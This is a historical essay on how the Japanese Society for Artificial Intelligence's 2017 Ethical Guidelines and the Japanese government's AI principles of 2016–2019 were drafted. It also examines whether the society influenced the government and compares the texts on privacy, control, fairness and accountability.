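# The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence and the Japanese Government's AI Principles

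## The society, the ministries and their principles, 2014 to 2019

The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (JSAI) is the learned society of Japan's AI researchers. On 28 February 2017 it published Ethical Guidelines for its members (the JSAI Guidelines), which have nine articles. Around the same time, the Japanese government was writing AI principles in both the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (the communications ministry) and the Cabinet Office, which coordinates policy across the ministries. The guidelines and principles that the society and the government produced between 2016 and 2019 were all soft law, meaning guidance that carries no legal penalty.

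JSAI began discussing ethics before the government did but did not publish first. Any judgement about whether the society shaped the government's principles, or the reverse, has to start with who wrote what and when.

### A journal cover and a committee

JSAI was founded in 1986, and its Ethics Committee, which dates from 2014, published recommendations for the society's fortieth anniversary in June 2026. In January 2014, JSAI relaunched its journal under a new title, *Artificial Intelligence*. The cover showed a young woman with a broom in her hand and a thick cable in her back. In the preface, *Announcement on name change and new cover design of the Journal of JSAI*, Matsuo and Kurihara (2014) told readers that the design "might have surprised many of you". Critics on social media called it sexist. By 10 January JSAI had apologised, as Agence France-Presse reported in *Japan academics sorry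 for 'robot' cleaning woman cover* (2014). The journal sold only 3,000 to 3,500 copies, according to Business Standard (2014), and the drawing had won a competition with about 100 entries. Yutaka Matsuo, who signed the preface, later chaired the Ethics Committee.

Wright (2023), in *The Development of AI Ethics in Japan*, treats the cover as the direct cause of the committee. He writes that Arisa Ema, a JSAI member who researches science, technology and society, successfully lobbied for an ethics committee during the backlash. Matsuo gave a more general explanation at an open discussion in May 2017. According to JSAI's Japanese report of the event (2017), he said that public attention to AI was rising and that the society set up the committee under its then president, Hitoshi Matsubara. Ema read out a comment at the same event that treated the committee's origin in the cover as common knowledge.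 Since Wright cites an earlier article by Matsuo and colleagues for the lobbying story, the two versions probably differ more in emphasis than in fact.

Despite that origin, the finished guidelines do not mention sexism or gender discrimination, as Wright points out. Wright argues that the committee treated the affair as a failure to communicate with the public, when the problem lay inside the profession. The criticism looks stronger when the guidelines are compared with the first public draft of June 2016, in which the committee ruled out discrimination by race, nationality, religion, sex, occupation or disability. In the final text (JSAI 2017), members need only take care not to discriminate when they develop AI, and the list of grounds is gone. Matsuo did not explain the deletion in the statement that accompanied the guidelines.

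### Drafting the guidelines

Matsuo recalled that the committee's members repeatedly discussed what AI ethics was without reaching a conclusion, and could not even agree on what AI was. They decided to settle the ethics of researchers first and build on that.

They also had a defensive motive. In slides for the society's 2016 annual meeting, the Ethics Committee (2016) warned that people outside the AI community might at any moment, without careful thought, issue something like "three laws of AI", an allusion to Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. The members did not want AI ethics to become a handy tool for politics or marketing, and thought researchers needed their own public voice to prevent this. They offered a code for researchers as one concrete proposal and wanted to hear whether people thought it was a good one.

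The committee put its *Code of Ethics for AI Researchers (Draft)* (2016) before an open discussion on 6 June 2016. The draft, already at version 3.1, had ten articles. The committee meant everyone who researches or develops AI to swear to observe it, whether or not they belonged to JSAI. According to a note at the top, the text was not final and did not give the society's official view.

Professor Shun Tutiya, one of the panellists that day, thought a code was indispensable. In *"The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence"?*, Tutiya (2016) argued that researchers were not yet entitled to talk about the ethics of AI because they had not decided what responsibility they bore to society for their own results. Tutiya added that they also needed to declare that they were not a cult, and compared the code to the Hippocratic oath. Tutiya was less impressed by the draft itself, because several articles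 overlapped and it lacked a clause requiring researchers to follow the code and make others follow it.

The remaining steps took almost nine months. The committee's dated notices show that it posted the draft online on 7 June and published replies to the comments from the hall on 30 June. It then received feedback online and comments from ethics specialists and the society's editorial committee. The Ethics Committee finished a revised version in December 2016. In the statement issued with the guidelines, Matsuo (2017) implied that the board of directors approved the December version. In May, however, Matsuo described a further round of comments and changes after December, which fits better with other members' memories of the board's role. JSAI announced the board's approval and published the guidelines on 28 February 2017.

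Between the draft and the final version, the code of ethics (*rinri kōryō*) became ethical guidelines (*rinri shishin*), addressed only to members of JSAI rather than to all AI researchers and developers. The committee merged six of the ten articles into three, which removed much of the overlap that Tutiya had complained of, and added one article on safety and another on the conduct of AI itself. The tone towards the public also changed, with researchers now expected to learn from society, whereas in the draft they were to enlighten it and correct its mistaken ideas about AI.

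In February 2017, Matsuo said the guidelines were "expressing what is obvious", namely that the society does research for the public's benefit, and were meant as the starting point for a dialogue. Matsuo quoted Tutiya's remark that the public should first know that AI researchers are not mad scientists.

### From "should" to "endeavour to"

On 24 May 2017 the committee presented the guidelines at the next annual meeting, where about half the audience came from outside JSAI. Someone in the hall asked whether the guidelines would restrict members' research. Matsuo answered that of course they would not, because JSAI was a free place. Matsuo added that people still had to discuss what researchers may and may not do, and hoped that members who followed the guidelines would find that their work did society more good.

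Hideaki Takeda, a committee member from the National Institute of Informatics, then explained that the board had preferred "endeavour to" over the draft's "should" so that the articles would not amount to duties. He said that members who felt a constraint should take it in a positive sense and not as regulation.

Comparing the two texts mostly supports Takeda's account. The draft required researchers to eliminate threats to human safety and ruled out any disadvantage for people who discover or report misuse of AI. In the final version, members endeavour to eliminate such threats and to prevent such disadvantage. But members still "must" respect the law, intellectual property and their contracts, and "must" warn of potential dangers in what they build. They also still have a duty to handle personal information properly. As written, the guidelines are therefore somewhat stricter than Matsuo's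 reply suggested.

Toyoaki Nishida of Kyoto University, another committee member, was not quite satisfied with that reply either. Nishida distinguished a constraint in the rules from a constraint in the researcher's mind. Nishida agreed that the guidelines would not lead directly to regulation, but said the committee had written them partly because researchers should not think only of papers and business, and guidelines that constrained nobody would fail to serve that purpose.

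In practice Matsuo's version prevailed. He had written in February that the society had no pressing plan to check manuscripts or research projects against the guidelines, and that the committee would consider a practical process only if most of the public and the members wanted one. Danit Gal of the engineers' association IEEE, a guest at the May meeting, predicted that the guidelines would play an important part in Japanese policy-making. By then the government had been working on its own principles for over a year.

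### The government's documents

| Date | Document | Issued by | Addressee | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2016 | Eight proposed principles for AI research and development | Communications ministry | G7 partners, as a basis for an international guideline for developers | None; a proposal for discussion |
| June 2016 | Draft code of ethics | JSAI Ethics Committee | All AI researchers and developers | None; not JSAI's official view |
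| February 2017 | JSAI Guidelines | JSAI | JSAI members | None; no compliance checks planned |
| March 2017 | Report of the Advisory Board on AI and Human Society | Cabinet Office | Chiefly an anxious public | None; expert advice |
| July 2017 | Draft AI R&D Guidelines for International Discussions (the 2017 R&D draft) | Communications ministry's expert panel | Developers | Non-binding soft law |
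| March 2019 | Social Principles of Human-Centric AI (the Social Principles) | Cabinet Office's expert council | Society as a whole, above all legislators and administrators | No penalties; government to reflect them in policy |
| August 2019 | AI Utilization Guidelines | Communications ministry's expert panel | Developers, service providers, other users and data providers | Non-binding soft law |

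The communications ministry was the first to publish. At a G7 meeting on information and communications technology in April 2016, it handed out a single undated sheet, *Proposal of Discussion toward Formulation of AI R&D Guideline*, with eight principles for networked AI, including transparency, controllability and privacy. The ministry wanted an international guideline for developers and pointed to the OECD's guidelines on privacy and security as the precedent.

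JSAI's first public draft came out in June 2016, so the order of events does not show the society leading. The ministry's panel kept all eight of its principles in its 2017 R&D draft and added only a ninth, on collaboration. Eight of that draft's nine principles were therefore public before anyone outside the society could read JSAI's articles. The committee's warning about outsiders with "three laws of AI" also dates from June 2016, weeks after the G7 meeting, but the members named nobody, so it would be a guess to say that they had the ministry in mind.

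The discussions began in a different order. Matsuo and Nishida (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence and Ethics*, write that JSAI's discussions began in 2014, those of the communications ministry's research institute in 2015 and those of the Cabinet Office's board in May 2016. Ideas could have passed from the society to the ministry in conversation before either published anything, though the dates alone cannot show that they did.

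There is slight evidence that the government also influenced the society. The Fifth Science and Technology Basic Plan, the government's research agenda for 2016 to 2021, states that "government and academic societies should also work on formulating ethical guidelines" as research advances. Wright reads the passage as continuing the approach of the JSAI Guidelines, but the plan predates them by a year. Matsuo did not mention the plan in February 2017, and it may have had no effect on the committee.

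Besides an international guideline, the communications ministry probably wanted a claim to AI policy. Wright interviewed three experts who had helped to draft the government's principles. One of them attributed the ministry's favourite phrase, "AI network society", to a "political struggle between three ministries" over AI. AI as an industry belonged to the economy ministry and AI as a technology to the science ministry, but networks were the communications ministry's business. Another interviewee traced the phrase to a Japanese way of thinking in which people and machines depend on each other. The bureaucratic explanation seems more plausible, but it rests on one interviewee's account.

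In October 2016 the communications ministry convened an expert panel, the Conference toward AI Network Society (the Network Society Conference). On 28 July 2017 the panel published the 2017 R&D draft, which contained what *Release of the Report 2017 of the Conference toward AI Network Society* (2017), from the ministry, called "nine principles for research and development". In the passages that Wright quotes, the panel put "NOT" in capitals to stress that nobody should treat the principles as a step towards regulation, and offered them to other countries as "non-regulatory and non-binding soft law". The panel took this approach partly because its members disagreed. Some computer scientists argued that humans would not be able to control future AI, and legal scholars replied that humans must control it. According to one of the drafters, only an abstract, soft-law text could satisfy both groups.

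The Cabinet Office's Advisory Board on AI and Human Society, set up in May 2016, studied the social and ethical issues that future AI might raise. Officials from five ministries, including the communications ministry, sat in on its meeting of 6 September 2016, according to the Cabinet Office's minutes (2016). JSAI's English report, *Open Discussion* (2017), records that Ema compared the available documents for the JSAI audience in May 2017 and described the board's March 2017 report as a response to public anxiety about AI. The JSAI Guidelines, by contrast, dealt mostly with the conduct of researchers, and the communications ministry had separated its guidance for engineers from the question of how AI would affect the public.

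By 2018 the Cabinet Office was pursuing a larger goal, which it called Society 5.0. The government had introduced the term in the Fifth Basic Plan to describe the society Japan should become, following the hunter-gatherer, agricultural, industrial and information societies. AI, robotics and networked devices would join the digital and physical worlds so closely that the economy could grow while social problems such as an ageing population eased. Wright regards this as largely a rebranding of promises that Japanese officials and companies had made about the information society since the end of the 1960s.

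The Social Principles were the ethical side of that programme. An expert council (the Principles Council, known during 2018 as the Review Council) drafted them and published them in March 2019 after a public consultation. The council wanted an "AI-Ready Society", which it defined as "a society adapted to the use of AI", so it wrote for society at large, "especially state legislative and administrative bodies". It left developers and businesses to draw up their own more detailed principles, and hoped for international agreement on those in a "non-regulatory, non-binding framework". The council's own seven principles also carried no penalties, but it asked the government to reflect them in policy. In June 2019 the government adopted them in its national AI Strategy, which gave them a standing that none of the earlier documents had.

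In August 2019, the communications ministry's panel finished the AI Utilization Guidelines, a companion text on the use of AI that it had drafted the year before. The guidelines pair ten principles with voluntary measures for putting each into practice. Wright finds the range of intended readers somewhat confusing, because "users" includes companies that provide AI services as well as their business and retail customers. As in 2017, the panel left detailed rules for particular sectors to separate discussions.

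## How AI researchers took part in writing the government's principles

Several researchers who discussed the JSAI Guidelines in public also sat on government panels, although JSAI had no seat of its own on the council that wrote the Social Principles. Yutaka Matsuo was on a government panel before either JSAI or the communications ministry had published any principles.

### Shared members

Four of the Principles Council's 25 members had taken part in JSAI's open discussion of May 2017. JSAI listed Arisa Ema as a moderator and Matsuo, Koichi Hori and Hiroshi Yamakawa as panellists. Hori was an engineering professor at the University of Tokyo, and Yamakawa ran the AI laboratory of the internet company Dwango. Matsuo chaired the Ethics Committee, but the programme does not establish whether the other three were members, since the panel also included guests such as Danit Gal.

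The surnames Takeda and Hattori appear on both lists but belong to different people. Haruo Takeda, chief engineer at Hitachi, and Yutaka Hattori of the Japan Medical Association were on the council. Hiromitsu Hattori of Ritsumeikan University and Hideaki Takeda were on JSAI's committee.

The Council for Social Principles of Human-centric AI listed an affiliation for every member, and none was JSAI. Matsuo sat as chairman of the Japan Deep Learning Association. The council did have room for people from organisations, since it listed its vice-chair, Hiroaki Kitano of Sony Computer Science Laboratories, first as head of an AI task force at the business federation Keidanren. So the government probably wanted the four for their own expertise or their other posts, rather than as delegates of the society.

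In February 2016, eight months before it convened the Network Society Conference, the communications ministry set up a panel of 37 experts, including many lawyers and economists. Osamu Sudoh, a professor of information studies at the University of Tokyo, was its chair and Susumu Hirano of Chuo University was deputy chair, according to the ministry's slides. Matsuo and Ema were members. The panel's interim report of 15 April contained the eight principles that the communications minister handed out at the G7 meeting two weeks later.

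By June 2016, when the Ethics Committee warned that outsiders might issue "three laws of AI", Matsuo had spent four months on a panel that was drafting principles for AI developers. The committee therefore very probably knew of the ministry's plans, though it may have had someone else in mind. Matsuo could also have carried the committee's ideas to the ministry, but the only contribution credited to Matsuo in the ministry's slides is a technical talk, given at the panel's first meeting, about the future of AI after deep learning. The panel used the talk as a source for its forecasts of how AI would change each sector of the economy.

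The table shows the members of the Principles Council who had links to JSAI's discussion or the ministry's two panels. It does not cover the Cabinet Office's advisory board of 2016–17.

| Member of the Principles Council | Affiliation on the council's list | Earlier seat on a ministry panel | Role in JSAI's discussion, May 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osamu Sudoh (chair) | University of Tokyo | Chaired both | None |
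| Susumu Hirano | Chuo University | Both | None |
| Takehiro Ohya | Keio University | Both | None |
| Noriko Kondo | Study Group for Elderly-assisting Technologies | Network Society Conference | None |
| Arisa Ema | University of Tokyo | 2016 panel | Speaker and moderator |
| Yutaka Matsuo | Japan Deep Learning Association | 2016 panel | Speaker and panellist |
| Koichi Hori | University of Tokyo | Network Society Conference | Panellist |
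| Hiroshi Yamakawa | Dwango | None known | Panellist |

At least seven of the 25 members had therefore served on a ministry panel, and four had appeared at JSAI's event. Three of those four had also served on a ministry panel, so the Cabinet Office could have found them through the ministry rather than through JSAI.

People who belonged to more than one body could have carried ideas between them, but shared membership does not show that they did, or in which direction. Any idea that Hori or Ema brought to a government panel could also have come from their own research rather than from the society. A proposal from a named person that later appears in the text would be stronger evidence.

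The overlap among the government's own panels is more significant, because Sudoh chaired all three and was closely involved in the drafting. At the council's meeting on 13 December 2018, Sudoh described receiving a colleague's revisions to the principle on innovation at three that morning. By about six, Sudoh had told the drafters which changes to accept or reject.

### Researchers and the 2017 R&D draft

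Hori may have influenced the conference's commentary on the principle of controllability in the 2017 R&D draft. According to the ministry's summary of the first meeting of the Network Society Conference, Hori suggested that keeping control of a whole network of AI systems might require other AI systems built to control them. The 2016 panel had listed many means of control, including emergency stops and limits on network access, but not this one. The conference's commentary on the 2017 principle included supervision by humans "or other trustworthy AI". This sequence is consistent with Hori's influence, though someone else may have made the same suggestion.

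Hori also said at that meeting that the guidelines should start from the user's point of view, and should not look down on people and try to enlighten them. Between June 2016 and February 2017, the Ethics Committee made a similar change to its own text, from enlightening the public to learning from it. Hori may have argued for this in both places, but it is equally possible that critics of the JSAI draft had made the point so often that many people in the field had adopted it.

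Other members of the conference questioned some of the engineers' views. Hori had argued in a presentation that a good society should ideally come about through people's own choices in a market. Ohya, a law professor, agreed in general but warned that those choices could harm minorities. He wanted the panel to distinguish interests that society may trade off against each other from those it may not, such as human rights.

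The ministry invited public comments before the conference completed the draft. Its draft replies address 13 points, and several comments seem to come from university laboratories.

One objection concerned artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could handle unfamiliar problems of many kinds as a person can. The commenter argued that nobody yet knew how to build it, and that guidelines covering such a distant technology could restrict the freedom of research. The ministry refused to exclude it. The draft was mainly about the specialised AI already in use, the ministry explained, but could also cover future systems that change their own outputs or programs by learning. It gave several reasons:

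- AI was developing fast and in uncertain directions, and experts disagreed about when general AI would arrive.
- Many experts saw specialised and general AI as points on a continuum, which made it hard to draw a line between them.
- Other leading discussions, in Japan and abroad, covered general AI too.
- The guidelines would not bind anyone.

The ministry added a sentence saying it expected discussion of the definition to continue as the technology developed. This was a small concession, since it left the draft's scope unchanged.

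Another commenter wanted the ministry to separate researchers from developers, exempt researchers working on advanced technology, and write a different guideline for them. The ministry refused this too, replying that a guideline for researchers alone would not be appropriate because research and development often happened together or overlapped. This answer is surprising because JSAI had published ethical guidelines for its own members only months earlier, yet the ministry neither pointed to them as the separate guideline the commenter wanted nor explained how they fitted with its own. The JSAI Guidelines seem to have played no part in the ministry's thinking, at least in this exchange.

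Researchers had more success on practical matters. One commenter complained that university laboratories could not realistically cut their experiments off from the internet. The ministry answered that the draft did not restrict work on connected systems, and did not apply at all to development inside a secure, logically closed test environment, even if the underlying machines were online. Another commenter asked whether experiments could be exempt from the principles on privacy, user assistance and accountability when the participants had consented. The ministry granted no formal exemption, but its answer would have come close to one for most laboratories. It said that a researcher who explained an experiment properly and obtained consent to limit the information or assistance given could count as having respected the principles towards that participant.

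The ministry rejected proposals to rename two principles and promised only to consider some of the broader comments. One commenter wanted rules against arming AI or letting it copy itself, and the ministry replied that the draft's commentary already took both dangers into account. After a complaint that the term "AI networking" was unclear, the ministry copied its definition from the accompanying report into the draft.

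The ministry summarised the comments without naming the people or organisations that sent them, and there is no known record of a submission from JSAI. Individual members may well have submitted comments. If JSAI itself did, nothing in the ministry's replies suggests that it treated the society's view differently from anyone else's.

### Drafting the Social Principles

According to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *報告書2018* (2018), the government launched the Principles Council on 8 May 2018 to produce principles it could take to the G7 and the OECD. The council met eight times that year. In *Analyzing the Discussion Process Leading to the Decision ...*, Maruyama (2023) used quantitative text analysis on the minutes of all eight sessions, tracking topics from one session to the next to explain how the principles took shape. This method can show when a subject came up and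 how prominent it was, but it is less suited to showing who persuaded whom than reading the exchanges themselves.

The ministry's earlier work most clearly affected what the council left out. By November 2018 the outline had two parts, one on principles for society and the other on principles for developers and businesses. According to the minutes of 6 November, Hirano argued that the council should not go deeply into the second part, because the Network Society Conference had already spent a year or two on those questions under Sudoh and the council could not match that in a few weeks. Hirano suggested that the council refer to the existing work and concentrate on the social principles, which were new. Kitano agreed that there was no time to repeat the work and no point in doing so. Sudoh replied that the two of them and the secretariat had already settled on this approach.

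The council kept to that division but included fewer references than Hirano had wanted. The December draft gave about six examples of principles for developers. The council removed them from the final version, where it mentions only that many countries, organisations and companies are discussing such principles, without naming the ministry's draft.

Hori's part in the clause on human rights is easier to follow. The minutes of 13 December show how the wording changed:

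1. The secretariat's first version listed particular values, such as freedom and equality.
2. Hori thought that readers might take a list to mean that AI could infringe anything not on it, and replaced it with a reference to rights guaranteed by the constitution.
3. Sudoh, wondering whose constitution this was, added "of Japan".
4. Kitano objected that Japan's constitution was almost impossible to amend, so the clause could fall behind if the idea of human rights expanded.

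Ohya then set out two solutions. The council could refer to "the constitution and international norms", which readers in each country would understand as their own constitution backed by treaties. Or it could refer only to fundamental human rights. That would cause fewer disputes, but a government might claim that preserving national unity was a human right. Shinnosuke Fukuoka, a lawyer, preferred the second solution because a totalitarian state could write a constitution without freedom of religion. Hori and Kitano supported the first.

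In the final text, AI must not infringe "the fundamental human rights guaranteed by the Constitution and international standards". Hori, a researcher who had discussed the JSAI Guidelines in public, thus helped to shape the first sentence of the first principle. But Hori's reason for the change was that a list could be misread, a law professor proposed the solution, and nothing in the exchange links the change to the society.

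Ema missed the December meeting, but colleagues passed on some of Ema's comments. Hiroshi Nakagawa of the research institute RIKEN corrected a repetition that Ema had noticed in a passage by Nakagawa and Hirano. Hori raised a more substantial point after talking to Ema. The draft spoke of the society that Japan should achieve "by using AI", and Hori feared that readers would think AI specialists arrogant for implying that every good society had to depend on their technology. Hinae Niori, who ran a company called manma, also wanted the passage rewritten, for a different reason. In the final text, the sentence that introduces the council's three basic values no longer mentions AI. The Ethics Committee had had a similar worry about how outsiders see AI researchers. This was the closest these discussions came to JSAI's own concerns, although Hori and Ema could have had the same worry without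 JSAI.

Hori was equally careful not to speak for an institution when abroad. At a G7 conference in Montreal that month, an aide to Canada's innovation minister asked for Japan's opinion of a planned international panel on AI. Hori and an official from the communications ministry answered, but Hori stressed that he was giving his personal views as a researcher.

### Preferred Networks and the meaning of "AI"

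The most complete record linking an outside proposal to the Social Principles begins with Preferred Networks, a Japanese machine learning company, which wrote to the council the day before its launch. In its opinion on the council's work, *「人間中心のAI社会原則検討会議」に対する意見* (2018), the company complained that people were using "AI" for quite different things and that principles suited to one could do harm when applied to another. It distinguished three meanings of the term, leaving aside AI as a field of research.

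The company regarded general AI as hypothetical, with no visible technical route to it. It criticised the communications ministry for basing discussion on a specially written story about a family with a humanlike household robot in the 2030s. The company argued that fiction was easy to follow but could distract people from the real risks they faced.

The company's example of a definition that covers information systems in general was the 2017 R&D draft, which defined AI software as software that changes its own outputs or programs while in use by learning from data, information or knowledge. The company pointed out that this definition includes an ordinary Japanese text-input program, because it reorders its suggestions according to what the user has typed before, and an online shop that adapts to its customers. It argued that anyone who wanted a definition this broad should drop the word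 "AI" and write principles for information systems.

**Statistical machine learning**, which includes deep learning, covers systems that engineers build by training them on data. If the council meant these systems, Preferred Networks wanted experts who understood the technology to lead the discussion. It also suggested replacing "AI society" with a phrase about the spread of "inductively developed" information systems.

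The commenter in the 2017 consultation had objected that the ministry's definition covered too much technology that did not exist yet. In its second point, Preferred Networks showed that the definition also covered a great deal of technology that everyone was already using.

Hiroshi Maruyama, a fellow at Preferred Networks (who did not write the text analysis), was a member of the council. By November 2018 the secretariat had proposed a footnote that would treat AI as "advanced information systems in general", which it said reflected the council's earlier discussions. In December the wording was "highly complex information systems in general", and Kitano asked for an explanation of why the council had chosen it. He said he had discussed the matter with Maruyama by email.

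Kitano said the wording was broad because AI had no clear definition and was usually used as one part of a larger system. If the principles covered only AI in a narrow sense, developers could escape them by denying that their product was AI, and everyone would waste time arguing about what counted as AI. Maruyama suggested that the explanation could go either in the text or in a separate set of questions and answers, and Sudoh preferred the separate set. In the end the council put both of Kitano's reasons in the introduction and concluded that it would "regard AI as 'highly complex information systems in general'".

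Preferred Networks probably influenced this passage, but only in part. The council adopted the scope the company had described under its second meaning but kept the word "AI", which the company had wanted it to drop in that case. The company had asked the council to choose one meaning and be explicit about it, without recommending the broad one over the others. Other people also pushed toward a broad definition. Toshio Iwamoto of NTT Data supported one because the public tended to equate AI with machine learning, and Sudoh reported that the OECD's experts had looked through a long list of definitions without agreeing on one.

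Even so, this case has several links that the JSAI case lacks: a dated proposal from a named organisation, an employee of that organisation on the council, and a vice-chair who acknowledged talking to him about the wording. When the members debated the definition and the human-rights clause that morning, they cited the OECD, the IEEE, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and international human-rights agreements, but not JSAI or its guidelines.

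## What the society's guidelines and the government's principles share, and where they differ

The JSAI Guidelines, the 2017 R&D draft and the Social Principles address many of the same topics, but most of what they share also appears in foreign AI guidelines of the period. The overlap is therefore weak evidence that JSAI influenced the government's principles, though members of the Principles Council may have absorbed ideas from JSAI without ever citing it.

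### The contents of the three texts

The first eight of JSAI's nine articles cover its members' conduct. In the Japanese original, members undertake to contribute to humanity (Article 1), respect the law (2), respect others' privacy (3), be fair (4), attend to the safety and control of AI (5), behave with integrity (6), take responsibility towards society for their research (7), and talk with the public while improving their own skills (8). Article 9 requires AI itself to be able to follow the same guidelines before it can become a member of society.

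The English version, *The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence Ethical Guidelines*, is stricter in places than the Japanese. In English, members "shall undertake and comply with these guidelines", whereas in Japanese they try to act with the guidelines in mind. A reader abroad could easily think the guidelines are more binding than they are.

The communications ministry's table comparing AI guidelines from Japan and abroad, *AIガイドライン比較表* (2019), lists the 2017 R&D draft's nine principles for developers: collaboration, transparency, controllability, safety, security, privacy, ethics, user assistance and accountability. Collaboration means that AI systems can connect and work with each other. Transparency means that people can verify a system's inputs and outputs and get an explanation of its results, though the panel did not expect developers to disclose algorithms, source code or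 training data.

The seven Social Principles are human-centric AI, education and literacy, privacy, security, fair competition, innovation, and a combined principle of fairness, accountability and transparency. The Principles Council wrote mainly about the conditions that Japan as a whole should create, while JSAI wrote about researchers and the ministry's panel wrote about systems.

### The ministry's comparison table

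The ministry's table has a row for each of 16 values and a column for each of nine documents. Besides the three texts above, it covers the ministry's own AI Utilization Guidelines and five foreign documents: the ethics guidelines of an EU expert group, the OECD's recommendation on AI, the IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*, the Asilomar AI Principles of the Future of Life Institute (an American non-profit), and the tenets of the Partnership on AI, a group founded by technology companies. In each cell, the ministry quoted or summarised the passages that it thought expressed the value. The same passage could appear in several rows, and the ministry left a cell empty if it found no match.

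These matches are the ministry's own judgement, and the table gives no criteria for them. The rows also reflect the ministry's interests. Each of the ten principles in its AI Utilization Guidelines has a row, but two of the seven Social Principles, fair competition and innovation, do not.

JSAI has entries in nine of the 16 rows, and both government texts have entries in all nine of those.

| Value | JSAI Guidelines | 2017 R&D draft | Social Principles |
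|---|---|---|---|
| Human dignity | Articles 1 and 9 | Ethics | Human-centric principle |
| Diversity and inclusion | Article 4 | Basic philosophy | Basic philosophy; human-centric and education principles |
| Sustainable society | Article 8 | Statement of purpose | Basic philosophy |
| Human intervention and controllability | Article 5 | Controllability | Human-centric principle |
| Privacy | Article 3 | Privacy | Privacy |
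| Fairness | Article 4 | Ethics | Fairness, accountability and transparency |
| Transparency | Article 6 | Transparency | Fairness, accountability and transparency |
| Safety | Articles 1, 2 and 5 | Safety | Security |
| Accountability | Articles 5, 6, 7 and 8 | Accountability | Fairness, accountability and transparency |

Some of the matches are loose. The ministry put Article 8 under sustainability, presumably because members hope to contribute to the peace and happiness of society. It did not put the article under education, although members also promise there to improve the public's understanding of AI.

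### Privacy, control, fairness and accountability

The three texts agree most closely on privacy, but they differ on how to protect it. JSAI's members accept a duty to handle personal information properly and lawfully, which adds little to what the law already requires. The ministry's panel asked developers to assess the effects on privacy in advance and to build protection into the design, for third parties as well as users. The Principles Council worried that AI can infer people's political views, finances and tastes from data about their behaviour, so handling the data correctly may not be enough. It wanted individuals to have a substantial part in managing their own data, and it applied its privacy principle to the government's use of AI too.

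The English version of JSAI's Article 5 is misleadingly headed "Security". The Japanese word, *anzensei*, means safety. The ministry followed the Japanese, placing the article under controllability, safety and accountability and leaving JSAI's cell in the security row empty. Someone who compared only the English texts would probably pair Article 5 with the government's two security principles, which are largely about attacks and unreliable systems. That pairing would be partly right, because Article 5 mentions confidentiality, but it would miss the article's main point.

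In Article 5, members acknowledge a responsibility for controlling AI and promise to keep controllability in mind, but they do not say how. The ministry's panel was more practical, suggesting that developers verify and validate a system beforehand, experiment in a sandbox (an isolated test environment), and have humans or other trustworthy AI supervise it. The Social Principles contain no such engineering advice. The ministry treated their requirement that people "judge and decide for themselves" how to use AI as the counterpart on controllability. That requirement applies to users and would hold even for a system that never malfunctioned.

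JSAI's guidelines have a separate article on fairness. Under it, members recognise that AI may bring unfairness and inequality into society, take care not to discriminate when they develop it, and try to make it equally available to everyone. The panel had no fairness principle in 2017, so the ministry cited a comment under the ethics principle about preventing unjust discrimination caused by prejudice in training data. The comment is narrower than JSAI's article but probably more useful to an engineer, because it specifies a cause of discrimination. The panel added a separate fairness principle in its later guidelines on the use of AI.

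The council covered more than either. It ruled out unjustified discrimination on grounds such as race, gender, nationality, age, political beliefs and religion. It wanted the public to know that bias in data can be statistical, come from social conditions, or be introduced by malicious users. It also treated fairness as an economic question and did not want AI to concentrate wealth and influence in the hands of a few.

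The guidelines and the principles differ most on accountability. Under JSAI's Article 7, members must check the results of the AI they have developed and warn society of potential dangers. They also try to prevent misuse and to ensure that people who discover or report it do not suffer for doing so. In the English version, this last effort becomes a guarantee that there "shall be no loss suffered" by such people. JSAI could hardly have kept that promise, since a learned society has no power over its members' employers. The ministry quoted only the duty to warn and marked the rest of the article as omitted, so its table does not show that JSAI had addressed protecting people who report misuse.

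The government's experts treated accountability mostly as explaining AI systems and answering for their effects, while JSAI's members also had to warn the public, which could go against the interests of whoever was funding their research. Neither the ministry's summary of the 2017 R&D draft nor the Social Principles includes such a duty or any protection for those who report misuse. The panel asked developers to explain their systems' technical characteristics to users and other interested parties, listen to their opinions, and share information with companies that provide AI services. The council wanted people to receive explanations suited to the situation, such as when AI is in use and how it obtains its data. It also held those who develop, supply and use AI responsible for the consequences, depending on the problem.

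In JSAI's *開催報告（詳細版）* (2017), the detailed Japanese report of the open discussion that May, Hideaki Takeda suggested that the next generation of AI research might need researchers to identify and assess the possible negative effects of their own work.

### Research ethics, AI ethics and ethical AI

A distinction that Ema drew at the same event helps explain these differences. Ema adapted it from neuroethics, which separates the ethics of neuroscience from the neuroscience of ethics.

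- **Research ethics** concerns the social responsibility of researchers and scientific misconduct, in any field.
- **AI ethics** concerns the principles and governance of AI development, as well as AI's social, legal and economic effects.
- **Ethical AI** means AI that itself behaves morally, which raises questions about rights, autonomy and the relationship between people and machines.

According to JSAI's English report, Ema placed the JSAI Guidelines mostly under research ethics, and the work of the ministry and the Cabinet Office under AI ethics. The IEEE and the Future of Life Institute dealt broadly with AI ethics and also touched on ethical AI. Ema thought that the further a document went beyond research ethics, the more the discussion needed to include people other than engineers.

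Ema spoke before either the 2017 R&D draft or the Social Principles came out, but the distinction fits both. The draft covers how to develop AI, while the Social Principles mostly cover its effects on society. A duty to raise the alarm applies to a person, so it belongs naturally in a code for researchers.

The distinction also explains most of the points that only one side includes. The council wanted AI literacy taught from early childhood to old age, with the basics of AI, mathematics and data science open to everyone. Under fair competition, it objected to countries or companies using a dominant position to collect data unfairly. Under innovation, it called for shared computing resources, data that can move across borders, and regulatory reform to remove obstacles. Individual researchers could do little about any of this. JSAI came closest on education, since its members also promise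 to support others who want to improve their skills, though this is a much smaller task than reforming the schools.

Only the ministry's panel made the interconnection of AI systems a principle. It asked developers to follow international standards, open up their interfaces and license essential patents fairly. The council mentioned interoperability when it described the society it wanted, but did not make it one of its seven principles. JSAI left it out. The subject matters more to a ministry responsible for networks than to a society of researchers.

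### Article 9

Article 9 is the only article in JSAI's guidelines on ethical AI, and neither government text has an equivalent. In the article's Japanese version, AI must be able to observe the guidelines as JSAI's members do before it can become a member of society or something similar. "Society" here means human society, not JSAI.

When the guidelines came out, Matsuo called the article unique to JSAI. It made the guidelines "reflexive", because they would also apply to what researchers built by following them, much as Asimov's laws apply to robots. The comparison was odd, because the committee had earlier warned about "three laws of AI". Matsuo defended the article mainly by saying it would start a discussion. People in Japan had grown up with the robot characters Astro Boy and Doraemon and could easily imagine AI as a member of society, and the EU was already debating whether to give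 robots legal personhood. Matsuo hoped readers would ask what it meant to be a member of society, and what it would mean for AI to comply with ethical guidelines.

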